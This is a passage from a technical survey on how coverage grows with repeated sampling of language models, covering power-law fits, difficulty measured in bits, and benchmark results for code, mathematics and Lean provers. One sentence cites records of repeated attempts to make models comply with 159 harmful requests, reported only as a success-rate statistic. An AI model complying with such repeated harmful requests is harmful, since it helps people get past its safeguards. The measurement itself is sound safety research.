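where a and b are positive constants for a given model and benchmark. Under this formula, −ln(coverage) is a power law, which falls by the same factor with every doubling of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is a puzzle. For a single task, −ln(coverage) approaches (1 − p)^k, which falls far faster than any power of k. They plotted the curves of individual problems and found the exponential decline on each one, even where the average followed a power law.

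Their explanation is that a few tasks with tiny success rates dominate the average. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly every task whose success rate is well above 1/k. Most of the remaining tasks have success rates around 1/k or lower, so how fast the unsolved share falls depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved this relationship in both directions. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at success rate p. If f(p) behaves like C · p^(b−1) near p = 0, then for large k

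−ln(coverage) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Conversely, if −ln(coverage) behaves like A · k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) must behave like (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1) near zero. This converse requires that no tasks have a success rate of exactly zero and that the density is free of wild oscillations near zero.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) briefly derive the power law in *More Bang for the Buck*. The unsolved share after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p). Substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows. The density contributes a factor of k^(−(b−1)) and the change of variable contributes 1/k, which multiply to k^(−b). The remaining integral is Γ(b), so the unsolved share is approximately C · Γ(b) · k^(−b) for large k. When coverage is close to one, −ln(coverage)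 nearly equals the unsolved share, so it follows the same power law.

With this density, the share of tasks that need more than B bits is (C/b) · 2^(−bB), so each further bit multiplies that share by 2^(−b). If success rates are spread evenly between zero and one, then b = 1, coverage is exactly k/(k + 1), and each doubling of attempts eventually halves the unsolved share. For Pythia 12B, a small open model from 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted b = 0.37 on 128 competition mathematics problems. At that exponent, each doubling leaves 77% of the unsolved tasks unsolved.

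In a power-law tail, the unsolved share after k attempts equals Γ(1 + b) times the share of tasks that need more than log2 k bits. For b between zero and one, that factor lies between 0.88 and 1, so coverage closely matches the cumulative distribution of difficulty among the hardest tasks.

A finite benchmark can follow a power law only up to some number of attempts, because it has a hardest task. Once the number of attempts far exceeds what that task needs, the unsolved share falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one such case, in records of repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. For most models, the share of requests that succeeded at least once followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, it rose faster than any power law allows. Every request to Llama succeeded within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of tiny success rates.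 The fitted tails of the other models can also depend on only a few tasks. By the formula for Pythia 12B, only about 16 of the 128 problems would remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

A benchmark need not have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that these tails appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to curves that form a clean power law.

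The exponent also depends on the model. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear model that learns to predict noisy targets, some much noisier than others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target lands close enough to the prediction. As training data grows, the hard tail thins and the exponent rises, up to a limit set by how many targets are very noisy. After that, more data still lowers the failure rate but no longer makes the curve steeper.

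### Average bits and average attempts

A heavy tail makes the average number of attempts a poor measure of a benchmark's difficulty. A task takes 1/p attempts on average, and Meir and colleagues show that the average over tasks is infinite when b is less than one. Each additional bit doubles the attempts a task takes, but more than half of the tasks that need at least B bits also need at least B + 1, so each level of difficulty adds more to the total than the one before. The average number of bits is still finite. If the share of tasks that need more than B bits is 2^(−0.37B), the average is 3.9 bits. On a real benchmark, the average number of attempts is also finite unless some task is impossible, but one or two of the hardest tasks may account for most of it.

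Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to cycle through the tasks, making one attempt at each and dropping those the model solves, than to work on each task until the model solves it. If a user works on one task at a time, the number solved grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power b. At b = 0.37, ten times as many attempts solve 2.3 times as many tasks. If the user cycles through a large enough pool of tasks instead, the number solved grows in proportion to the attempts.

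This works because a failure is evidence that a task is hard. In a power-law tail, after k failed attempts at a task, the next attempt succeeds with a probability of about b/k. After 1,000 failures at b = 0.37, the probability is about 1 in 2,700, or 11.4 bits. The estimate comes from the distribution of the other tasks, since the failures alone would also be consistent with a task that no number of attempts could solve.

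### Straight lines, power-law tails and the fitted formula

Coverage curves with a straight stretch on a logarithmic axis, with a power-law tail, or that follow Brown and colleagues' formula imply different distributions of difficulty, although they can look alike over a limited range. The table gives the share of tasks still unsolved in an example of each. In the first, difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 20 bits. In the second, the share of tasks that need more than B bits is 2^(−0.37B). The third uses the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Pythia 12B, a = 4.113 and b = 0.37, and extends the formula far beyond the data.

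| Attempts | Evenly from 0 to 20 bits | Power-law tail | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| 32 | 70.7% | 24.5% | 68.0% |
| 1,024 | 45.8% | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 32,768 | 21.1% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| 1,048,576 | 1.6% | 0.53% | 2.4% |
| 33,554,432 | essentially 0 | 0.15% | 0.67% |

Each row has 32 times as many attempts as the one above it. With an even range of difficulty, each step lowers the unsolved share by about 25 percentage points until few tasks are left, and the remainder then vanishes. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the same for the reciprocal distribution, which is an even spread in bits between two limits. This distribution has no power-law tail. In the power-law example, each step soon leaves 28% of the remaining tasks unsolved, however few remain. The fitted formula approaches that ratio only when coverage is high. From 32 to 1,024 attempts, it leaves 40%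 unsolved.

The fitted formula is nearly a straight line in the middle of its range. It is steepest at 37% coverage, where it rises by about 0.255 · b per doubling, or 9.4 points for b = 0.37. Its slope stays within a tenth of that maximum from 22% to 54% coverage. Covering that range takes a twelvefold increase in attempts at b = 0.37, and more than a hundredfold increase at b = 0.194, the value for the smallest Pythia model. A straight stretch of that length is weak evidence about the hardest tasks, because it fits both a benchmark whose difficulty stops at 20 bits and one whose difficulty has no upper limit.

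The formula cannot be right for these models at very small k. For any set of tasks, doubling the attempts can at most double coverage, because the second half of the attempts has the same chance of success as the first. But for Pythia 12B the formula gives 1.6% at one attempt and 4.1% at two, which is 2.5 times as much. The formula is therefore an approximation for larger numbers of attempts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with k + c in place of k. The added constant reduces the relative jump from one attempt to two, which can remove the conflict.

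### Averages, impossible tasks and individual tasks

Taking the logarithm of a benchmark's average single-attempt success rate can badly underestimate the average difficulty of its tasks in bits. Suppose half of the tasks need one bit and half need 15. They need eight bits on average, but their mean success rate is almost exactly 1/4, which corresponds to two bits. The easy tasks account for nearly all of the successes, so the mean would hardly change if the hard tasks needed 50 bits. The coverage curve shows the two groups, since it climbs to 50% within about ten attempts and stays near there for the next thousand.

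*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that treating every task as having the mean success rate never underestimates coverage, and that the overestimate grows as success rates become more spread out. It reports figures from Brown and colleagues' records for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, where the mean success rate was 27%. If every problem had that rate, 13 attempts would give 98% coverage, but the measured coverage was 98% after 10,000 attempts.

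Tasks that a model can never solve cap the curve. Bay and Yearick show that coverage rises towards one minus the share of tasks with p = 0 as the number of attempts grows. (Majority voting has a separate and often lower ceiling, covered in a later section.) A success rate can be exactly zero if, for example, the sampler discards unlikely tokens or cuts answers off before a solution could end. A finite number of attempts cannot distinguish such a task from a very hard one. A task that needs 30 bits has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being solved in 10,000 attempts. So if a curve flattens at 90%, the remaining tasks may be impossible or may need far more attempts than the plot covers, and their average number of bits is unknown in either case.

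A coverage curve also shows only how difficulty is distributed across tasks, not which tasks are hard. If one model usually solves the tasks in the first half of a benchmark and rarely solves those in the second, and another model does the reverse at the same rates, their curves are identical. Estimating the difficulty of a particular task requires counting the successes on that task, and the margin of error is wide when successes are rare.

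### Whether attempts at the same task are independent

This theory assumes that attempts at a given task are independent and share one success rate. The exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted for individual problems do not test this assumption, because the standard estimator of pass@k uses only the number of successes. It gives the same, nearly exponential curve whether the successes were scattered through the run or came in a single burst.

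Bay and Yearick tested the assumption with records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, another small Meta model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model had made 256 attempts per problem in each of five sessions, always with the same settings. If the attempts within a session depended on one another, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance explains. Bay and Yearick expressed this excess variation as a correlation, which is zero if attempts are independent and one if the attempts in each session either all succeed or all fail. The correlation was about 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009.

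Pooling the attempts at all problems gave a larger correlation, about 0.40, between two attempts at the same problem, because problems differ in difficulty. Two attempts at an easy problem usually both succeed, and two at a hard one usually both fail, even if neither attempt affects the other.

For problems of medium difficulty, a correlation of 0.0007 is negligible. At a success rate of one half, it means the rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Attempts should also be independent here because, as Bay and Yearick note, standard sampling draws each one separately given the prompt. Dependence is more plausible when a provider changes the model during a run, or when a software agent's attempts share files.

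Rare successes are more sensitive to correlation between attempts in the same session. The standard deviation of the success rate between sessions, relative to its mean p, is about the square root of the ratio of the correlation to p. For a task that needs ten bits, a correlation of 0.0007 would allow a standard deviation of 85% of the mean. If the rate followed a beta distribution, a common model for uncertain probabilities, a session of 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 53% of the time, compared with 63% if the rate were constant. A session of 10,240 attempts would include one 95% of the time instead of nearly always. At 1,024 attempts, the task would look about 0.4 bits harder than it is.

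These records are not enough to determine whether hard tasks have a correlation of that size. A single figure for all 500 problems mostly reflects those with many successes, and a ten-bit task would have produced no successes in about three out of four sessions. A direct test on such tasks would need several sessions of many thousands of attempts each to produce enough successes in every session to compare.

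## Sampling experiments with automatic checkers

The average slope of a coverage curve is the gain in coverage divided by the number of times the attempts doubled, so it can be calculated from published coverage at two attempt counts. If coverage rises from 20% at one attempt to 50% at 1,024, it gains 30 percentage points over ten doublings, or three points per bit. On average, then, about 3% of the tasks lie in each one-bit interval of difficulty. The experiments below checked attempts with test suites, proof checkers or known answers. Their slopes are calculated this way from the coverage the researchers reported, and the calculation assumes the checkers make no errors.

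### A million programs per problem

The largest numbers of attempts come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters that wrote up to a million programs per problem. The problems came from CodeContests, whose 117 validation and 165 test problems are all newer than the training data.

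To make the programs more varied, the team put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts and had the model write half of the programs in Python and half in C++. A problem's success rate is therefore an average over this mixture of prompts.

Coverage rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, and more steeply for larger models. The paper shows these curves only as plots, but gives exact figures for a stricter measure, in which the system can submit only ten of its programs per problem. The system discards every program that fails the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of the total, and submits ten of the rest. On the validation problems, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% with 1,000 programs, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Each factor of ten is 3.3 bits, so the slope fell from 2.1 percentage points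 per bit to 1.3 and then 1.1.

The limit of ten submissions explains at least part of this flattening. Once more than ten programs for a problem pass the example tests, further sampling no longer helps, because it doesn't change the share of passing programs that are correct. The curves plotted without that limit bend less.

For nine of the 117 validation problems, none of the million programs passed even the example tests. If a million attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about three in a million, so each of these problems needs at least 18.3 bits when the example tests are the checker.

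The same paper reprints results for Codex on APPS, an older collection of programming problems at three difficulty levels. As the number of attempts increased from 1 to 1,000, coverage rose from 4.1% to 25.0% on introductory problems, from 0.14% to 3.7% on interview problems and from 0.02% to 3.2% on competition problems. The slopes are 2.1, 0.36 and 0.32 percentage points per bit, respectively. However, the APPS tests accept many wrong programs.

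### Five task sets with up to 10,000 attempts

Brown and colleagues extended these measurements to publicly available models and to tasks other than competitive programming. They used five task sets:

- GSM8K, 128 word problems at primary-school level
- MATH, 128 harder word problems from mathematics competitions
- MiniF2F-MATH, 130 problems from MATH restated as theorems in Lean
- CodeContests, 140 of the test problems described above
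- SWE-bench Lite, 300 reported issues in real software projects

The checkers for GSM8K and MATH compared final answers with a key. Each task got 10,000 attempts, except on SWE-bench Lite, where cost limited the number to 250.

On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That rise of 40 points over eight doublings is 5.0 points per bit, or about 15 issues in each one-bit interval. Some of the test suites give inconsistent verdicts, but the curve looks similar without those issues. With five attempts the model solved 29.6%, so the slope averaged 5.9 points per bit up to there and 4.7 after that. With the even spread of 5% per bit described earlier, a single attempt would solve only 7.2%. The measured 15.9% means that the benchmark has an additional group of issues that are easy for this model.

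Pythia-160M, a very small model, raised its coverage of MATH from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. That is an average of 4.3 points per bit, or doubling of attempts, but the gains were uneven. Coverage after 16 attempts cannot exceed 16 times the single-attempt rate, or 4.3%, so the other 53 points must have come in the last 9.3 doublings, at 5.7 points per bit or more. For this model, hardly any MATH problems need fewer than four bits, and roughly half need between four and 13.

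Some of those successes may be guesses, because the checker tests only the final answer. A model that guessed evenly among the whole numbers below 1,000 would hit any given answer in that range about once in 1,000 attempts, which is about ten bits. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that more than 90% of it was valid. That model is about fifty times the size of Pythia-160M, so the result may not apply to the smaller model.

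On CodeContests, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues describe this as an increase of more than 300 times. The gain is only 0.5 percentage points per bit, because the model solved ten of the 140 problems.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem on MATH, because it nearly ran out of unsolved tasks. Its coverage rose from 27% with one attempt to 82.9% with 100 and 98.4% with 10,000, leaving two problems unsolved. The slope was 8.4 percentage points per bit up to 100 attempts and 2.3 after that.

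GSM8K was easier still for the same model. The model answered 84 of the 128 problems correctly in more than three quarters of its attempts, so each of these needs less than 0.4 bits. Another 29 need between 0.4 and 2 bits, ten need between 2 and 3.3, and only five need more, so nearly all of the curve's rise comes in the first few doublings of the number of samples. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem but one, whose answer key turned out to be wrong. When coverage is nearly complete, a task may look very hard only because the benchmark has an error.

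Brown and colleagues fitted their formula to points spaced evenly along the logarithmic axis of each curve. It fit most of the curves closely but did poorly on MiniF2F-MATH, especially for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Those curves can still be read in bits, because the poor fit only means that these theorems are not distributed as the formula requires.

The sampling settings may also have made some tasks impossible. Brown and colleagues cut off Lean proofs at 200 tokens, and for CodeContests they used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. These settings could therefore explain a flat stretch at the end of the curves, and a run with a higher token limit might solve some of the remaining tasks.

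The eight Pythia models solved none of 140 CodeContests problems, although each model made 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. At 95% confidence, each model's success rates on the 140 problems add up to no more than about three in 10,000, so even the easiest problem has a difficulty of at least 11.7 bits for that model, if the model can solve it at all.

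### Problems chosen because models fail on them

By 2025, open models could solve nearly all the problems in common mathematics benchmarks within about a thousand attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built a benchmark from problems that such models fail to solve. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems and removed those whose answers are hard to check automatically. They then kept problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reasoning model, failed to solve in 16 attempts. To verify the answer keys, they also required one of two stronger OpenAI models to reproduce the answer. Further sampling and removing duplicates left 184 problems. They gave 21 models with up to eight billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each. The final benchmark contains the 181 problems that at least one of these models never solved.

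Coverage after 1,024 attempts ranged from 12.7% for OLMo-7B to 71.3% for Qwen3-8B. The paper gives no figures for single attempts, but coverage cannot be below zero, so these two models gained on average at most 1.3 and 7.1 percentage points per bit over the ten bits from 1 to 1,024 attempts. For nearly all the models, coverage rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, with early signs of flattening towards the end.

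Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plot the average gain from each additional 64 attempts, which shrinks steadily. This is weaker evidence of flattening than it looks. Going from 64 to 128 attempts is a full doubling, while going from 960 to 1,024 is less than a tenth of one. Even on a straight curve, where every doubling adds the same amount, the gain per 64 attempts would fall to about one eleventh of its starting value over that range.

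The selection of problems shaped the curves. A problem that needs two bits from the DeepSeek model had a 1% chance of remaining unsolved after 16 attempts, one that needs four bits had a 36% chance, and one that needs six had a 78% chance. The benchmark therefore contains few problems below about three bits for that model, though they may have been common among the original candidates. The slope describes the distribution of difficulty after this filtering.

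Selection also complicates the main use of the benchmark, which is to test whether further training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Three models trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 6, 9 and 11 of the 115 problems that it had failed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a model without further training to score close to zero when it retries its own failures, but a model will fail a ten-bit problem in all of its first 1,024 attempts 37% of the time, and may well solve it in the next 1,024. The base model had solved 66 of the 181 problems in ten doublings of the number of attempts. At that average rate, it would solve six or seven of the remaining 115 in one more doubling. Resampling alone could therefore account for much of the three models' improvement. It could not explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on reasoning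 from a stronger model and solved 77 of the 116 problems that its base version had failed.

The problems that are hardest for the models do not seem especially hard for people. A GPT-5 model rated the problems for human difficulty on a ten-point scale, and the median was 4. None of the 41 problems that all eleven base models failed to solve was rated above 6.5.

### Lean provers

Lean provers are models trained to write proofs that the Lean checker accepts. They suit this kind of measurement because the checker is strict and a guessed answer doesn't count without a proof. Developers often publish results for several different numbers of attempts, usually on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 school-level competition problems.

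In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare their own models with earlier ones. They count an attempt as correct only if it compiles without gaps and contains the original theorem word for word. In the earlier results they list, the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. The gain is 6.5 points over eight doublings, or about 0.8 points per bit. The seven-billion-parameter version rose from 75.6% to 82.0%, at almost the same rate per bit.

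Newer provers start higher and gain less from additional attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B went from 88.1% to 92.2% over the same range of attempts, and Pythagoras-Prover-32B, published in June 2026, went from 89.8% with 32 attempts to 93.0% with 2,048. Both gained 0.5 points per bit. At these high success rates, differences between curves depend on a handful of problems. The smaller Pythagoras-Prover-4B averaged 0.4 points per doubling over the five doublings before its last, then gained 1.7 points in the last one by solving four more problems.

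Leang and colleagues regard MiniF2F as nearly exhausted. Four recent provers all solved the same 83% of it, and all four failed on the same 22 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, likewise says such scores suggest that the benchmark has little room left, and cautions against concluding from them that theorem proving is broadly solved.

Coverage is much lower on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university-level competition problems. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of them with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. Its coverage rose from 7.1% to 13.8%, or 1.1 percentage points per bit. The number of new solutions per doubling fell from 11 to an average of 7 and then to 5. The curve may be starting to flatten, but counts this small vary a good deal by chance. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 problems with 32 attempts and 47 with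 1,024, a gain of 0.7 points per bit.

Researchers sampled older provers even more heavily. *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL at 60.2% on MiniF2F with 102,400 attempts, or 16.6 bits, and the first Goedel-Prover at 64.7% with 25,600. Leang and colleagues report that the first Goedel-Prover scored 57.6% with 32 attempts and 62.7% with 3,200. Its score therefore rose by 0.8 percentage points per bit between 32 and 3,200 attempts and by 0.7 per bit over the next three doublings, so the curve stayed nearly straight across almost ten bits.

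Many other results for provers do not fit on a coverage curve. Some systems build a proof one step at a time by searching a tree of partial proofs, and their developers measure budgets in search passes, branches or intermediate states. According to *From Solvers to Research*, such budgets generally cannot be converted into a number of independent attempts.

Attempt counts are also hard to interpret when a system revises failed proofs. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that uses Lean's error messages to correct its work. With corrections, it proved one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad within a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without them, the same problem took a budget of 8,192 attempts. Counting attempts would suggest a difficulty of 6 to 8 bits with corrections and 13 bits without, although the theorem and checker were the same. Only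 the 13-bit figure estimates the bits needed, because in the other case Lean's feedback let the system divide the search into smaller corrections, much as a stepwise checker does.

For the same reason, a prover that revises its work can look better or worse depending on how compute is measured. Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts per problem, each including up to three drafts. Leang and colleagues estimated the attention computation in each approach. By that measure, 1,024 fresh attempts per problem by Pythagoras-Prover used slightly less compute than those 184 attempts and solved 88 problems.

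### Slopes compared

The table lists these results. The range in bits runs from the logarithm of the smallest number of attempts to the logarithm of the largest. The AlphaCode row uses the measure with ten submissions.

| Model and task set | Attempts | Range in bits | Coverage at start | Coverage at end | Points per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B, CodeContests validation set | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 10.0–19.9 | 16.9% | 31.8% | 1.5 |
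| Codex, APPS introductory problems | 1 to 1,000 | 0–10.0 | 4.1% | 25.0% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 1 to 250 | 0–8.0 | 15.9% | 56% | 5.0 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 1 to 10,000 | 0–13.3 | 0.27% | 57% | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 to 10,000 | 6.6–13.3 | 82.9% | 98.4% | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 1 to 10,000 | 0–13.3 | 0.02% | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-Beyond | 1 to 1,024 | 0–10.0 | not given | 71.3% | at most 7.1 |
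| OLMo-7B, MATH-Beyond | 1 to 1,024 | 0–10.0 | not given | 12.7% | at most 1.3 |
| First Goedel-Prover, MiniF2F | 32 to 25,600 | 5.0–14.6 | 57.6% | 64.7% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, MiniF2F | 32 to 8,192 | 5.0–13.0 | 82.4% | 88.9% | 0.8 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B, MiniF2F | 32 to 2,048 | 5.0–11.0 | 89.8% | 93.0% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 32 to 1,024 | 5.0–10.0 | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.7 |
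| Pythagoras-Prover, PutnamBench | 32 to 2,048 | 5.0–11.0 | 7.1% | 13.8% | 1.1 |

Models with equal slopes can solve very different shares of their remaining tasks with each doubling of samples. Gemma-2B on CodeContests and Pythagoras-Prover-32B on MiniF2F both gain about 0.5 points per bit, but Gemma-2B has 93% of its tasks unsolved and Pythagoras-Prover-32B only 7%. Each doubling therefore solves about 0.6% of Gemma-2B's remaining tasks and about 6% of Pythagoras-Prover-32B's. Even 6% is far below the 23% per doubling of the power law fitted to Pythia 12B, so the unsolved MiniF2F problems must be spread over many more bits, or some of them must be impossible for these provers.

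The curves cannot separate those two explanations, because failures set only a lower limit on difficulty. For a task that the model fails k times in a row, the 95% lower limit on the bits needed is about log2 k − 1.6. By this rule, each SWE-bench Lite issue still unsolved after 250 attempts needs at least 6.4 bits, and each MiniF2F problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B failed to prove in 8,192 attempts needs at least 11.4. Extending a curve past its last point requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

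The slopes also do not carry over to tasks outside the benchmark, even very similar ones. Leang and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite the MiniF2F theorems, for example by generalizing a statement or changing its numbers. They kept the two versions of each theorem that differed most from the others. With 32 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 85.0% of the rewritten theorems and 89.8% of the originals. This 4.8-point drop is larger than the 3.2 points the prover gained on the originals by going from 32 attempts to 2,048. Some of the new versions may be harder mathematically, and some of the originals may have been in the prover's training data, but the scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

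## Experiments with tests that make mistakes

The slopes above depend on the assumption that every accepted attempt is correct and every rejected one is wrong. Test suites, the usual checkers for code, make both kinds of error. A suite rejects only the mistakes that its tests trigger, so it can accept wrong code. It may also check for details that aren't in the task description, and so reject correct code.

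### Wrong programs that pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of simple Python tasks, because both have extended versions with many more tests. The original tests served as the checker, and an accepted program counted as correct if it also passed the extended tests. They used at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, with models ranging from Vicuna 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o.

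Many of the wrong programs had simple bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated each number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even unlimited attempts can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that are correct, so some of the weaker models could never match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

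Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. These counts exclude 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The remaining data therefore show how often tests accept wrong programs, but not how often they reject correct ones.

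Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a set penalty of between zero and eight points, and a task with no accepted program scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The best number was often below ten, but at low penalties it was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, because their wrong acceptances built up slowly. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

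It is also hard to find the best number of attempts from a measured curve, because the highest point may be highest by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied this problem in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* for attempts ranked by a score. On a 100-question benchmark, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee that every point up to 64 attempts is accurate to within about three percentage points. Their method used 79,133.

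### Why wrong acceptances build up on hard tasks

In these experiments, acceptances that came after many attempts were more likely to be wrong than early ones. This can happen even if attempts are independent, because the mix of tasks changes as the search goes on. Stroebl and colleagues summarize the HumanEval results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with two groups of tasks. The model succeeds in 87% of attempts on the easy group, which makes up 58% of the tasks, and in 13% of attempts on the hard group. In both groups, the tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. The table follows from these figures.

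| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

Most easy tasks have an accepted program after one attempt. By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the user should stop after two attempts.

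This is not visible in averages over all tasks. The model's average success rate is 56%. With a false positive rate of 25%, we would predict from that average that unlimited attempts would give a correct program 84% of the time, but the two groups together give 72%.

The false positive rate also varies between tasks, and averaging it can produce an error in the other direction. Suppose half of the hard tasks had perfect tests and the other half had tests that accept 50% of wrong programs. The average rate would still be 25%, but with unlimited attempts the model would return a correct program on 62% of the hard tasks, compared with 37% if every task had a 25% rate.

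Iyengar measured the effect of such averaging on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using language models as judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts per answer, instead of a single verdict, raised the success rate at 64 attempts by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one based on each task's own error rates predicted 4.6.

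### A measured error rate in bits

The hard HumanEval tasks have a success rate of 13%, which corresponds to 2.9 bits of difficulty. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, or 35% of all attempts, so returning the first accepted program takes only 1.5 bits. Only 37% of accepted programs are correct, which accounts for the other 1.4 bits. Measuring difficulty with the original tests would therefore make these tasks seem about half as hard as they are.

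The gap widens as tasks get harder. A suite that accepts a quarter of wrong programs, and correct ones at least as often, accepts at least a quarter of all programs, so no task can appear to need more than two bits. A ten-bit task would look like a two-bit task, and 99.6% of the accepted programs would be wrong. In general, a false positive rate f caps the difficulty that a coverage curve can show at log2(1/f) bits.

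### Error rates that change with the model

The cap depends on the model as well as the tests. Iyengar reanalysed the programs from Stroebl and colleagues' study and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong attempts from Vicuna 7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost matched the ranking by single-attempt accuracy. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. At these rates, the tests could measure at most about six bits of difficulty for Vicuna and 1.7 bits for GPT-4o.

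This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the two rates have different denominators. Iyengar's is the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept, and Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. For example, a weak model might solve a task 1% of the time and a strong model 90% of the time. If the tests accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong attempts and 31% of the strong model's, 60% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The weak model writes so many wrong programs that the few that pass outnumber its correct ones.

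Language model judges can have far higher error rates than tests. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a single call to one of eight judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.8. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which raised the odds slightly less. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further verdicts mostly repeated the same mistakes.

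More tests may not help either if a model writes them. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left this question open. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines code generation from prompts that contain a false premise. With 64 candidate programs per task, adding model-written tests hardly reduced how often the selector missed a correct program, because the extra tests relied on the same false premise.

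Iyengar measures the error rates on a small labelled sample, then uses them to decide how many attempts to make, with which models, and how strict the checker should be. The best strictness depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in real software projects, an agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5%. Filtering its patches through a language-model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The planning method therefore used no judge for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one from four. On each of several such problems, at least one version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one problem.

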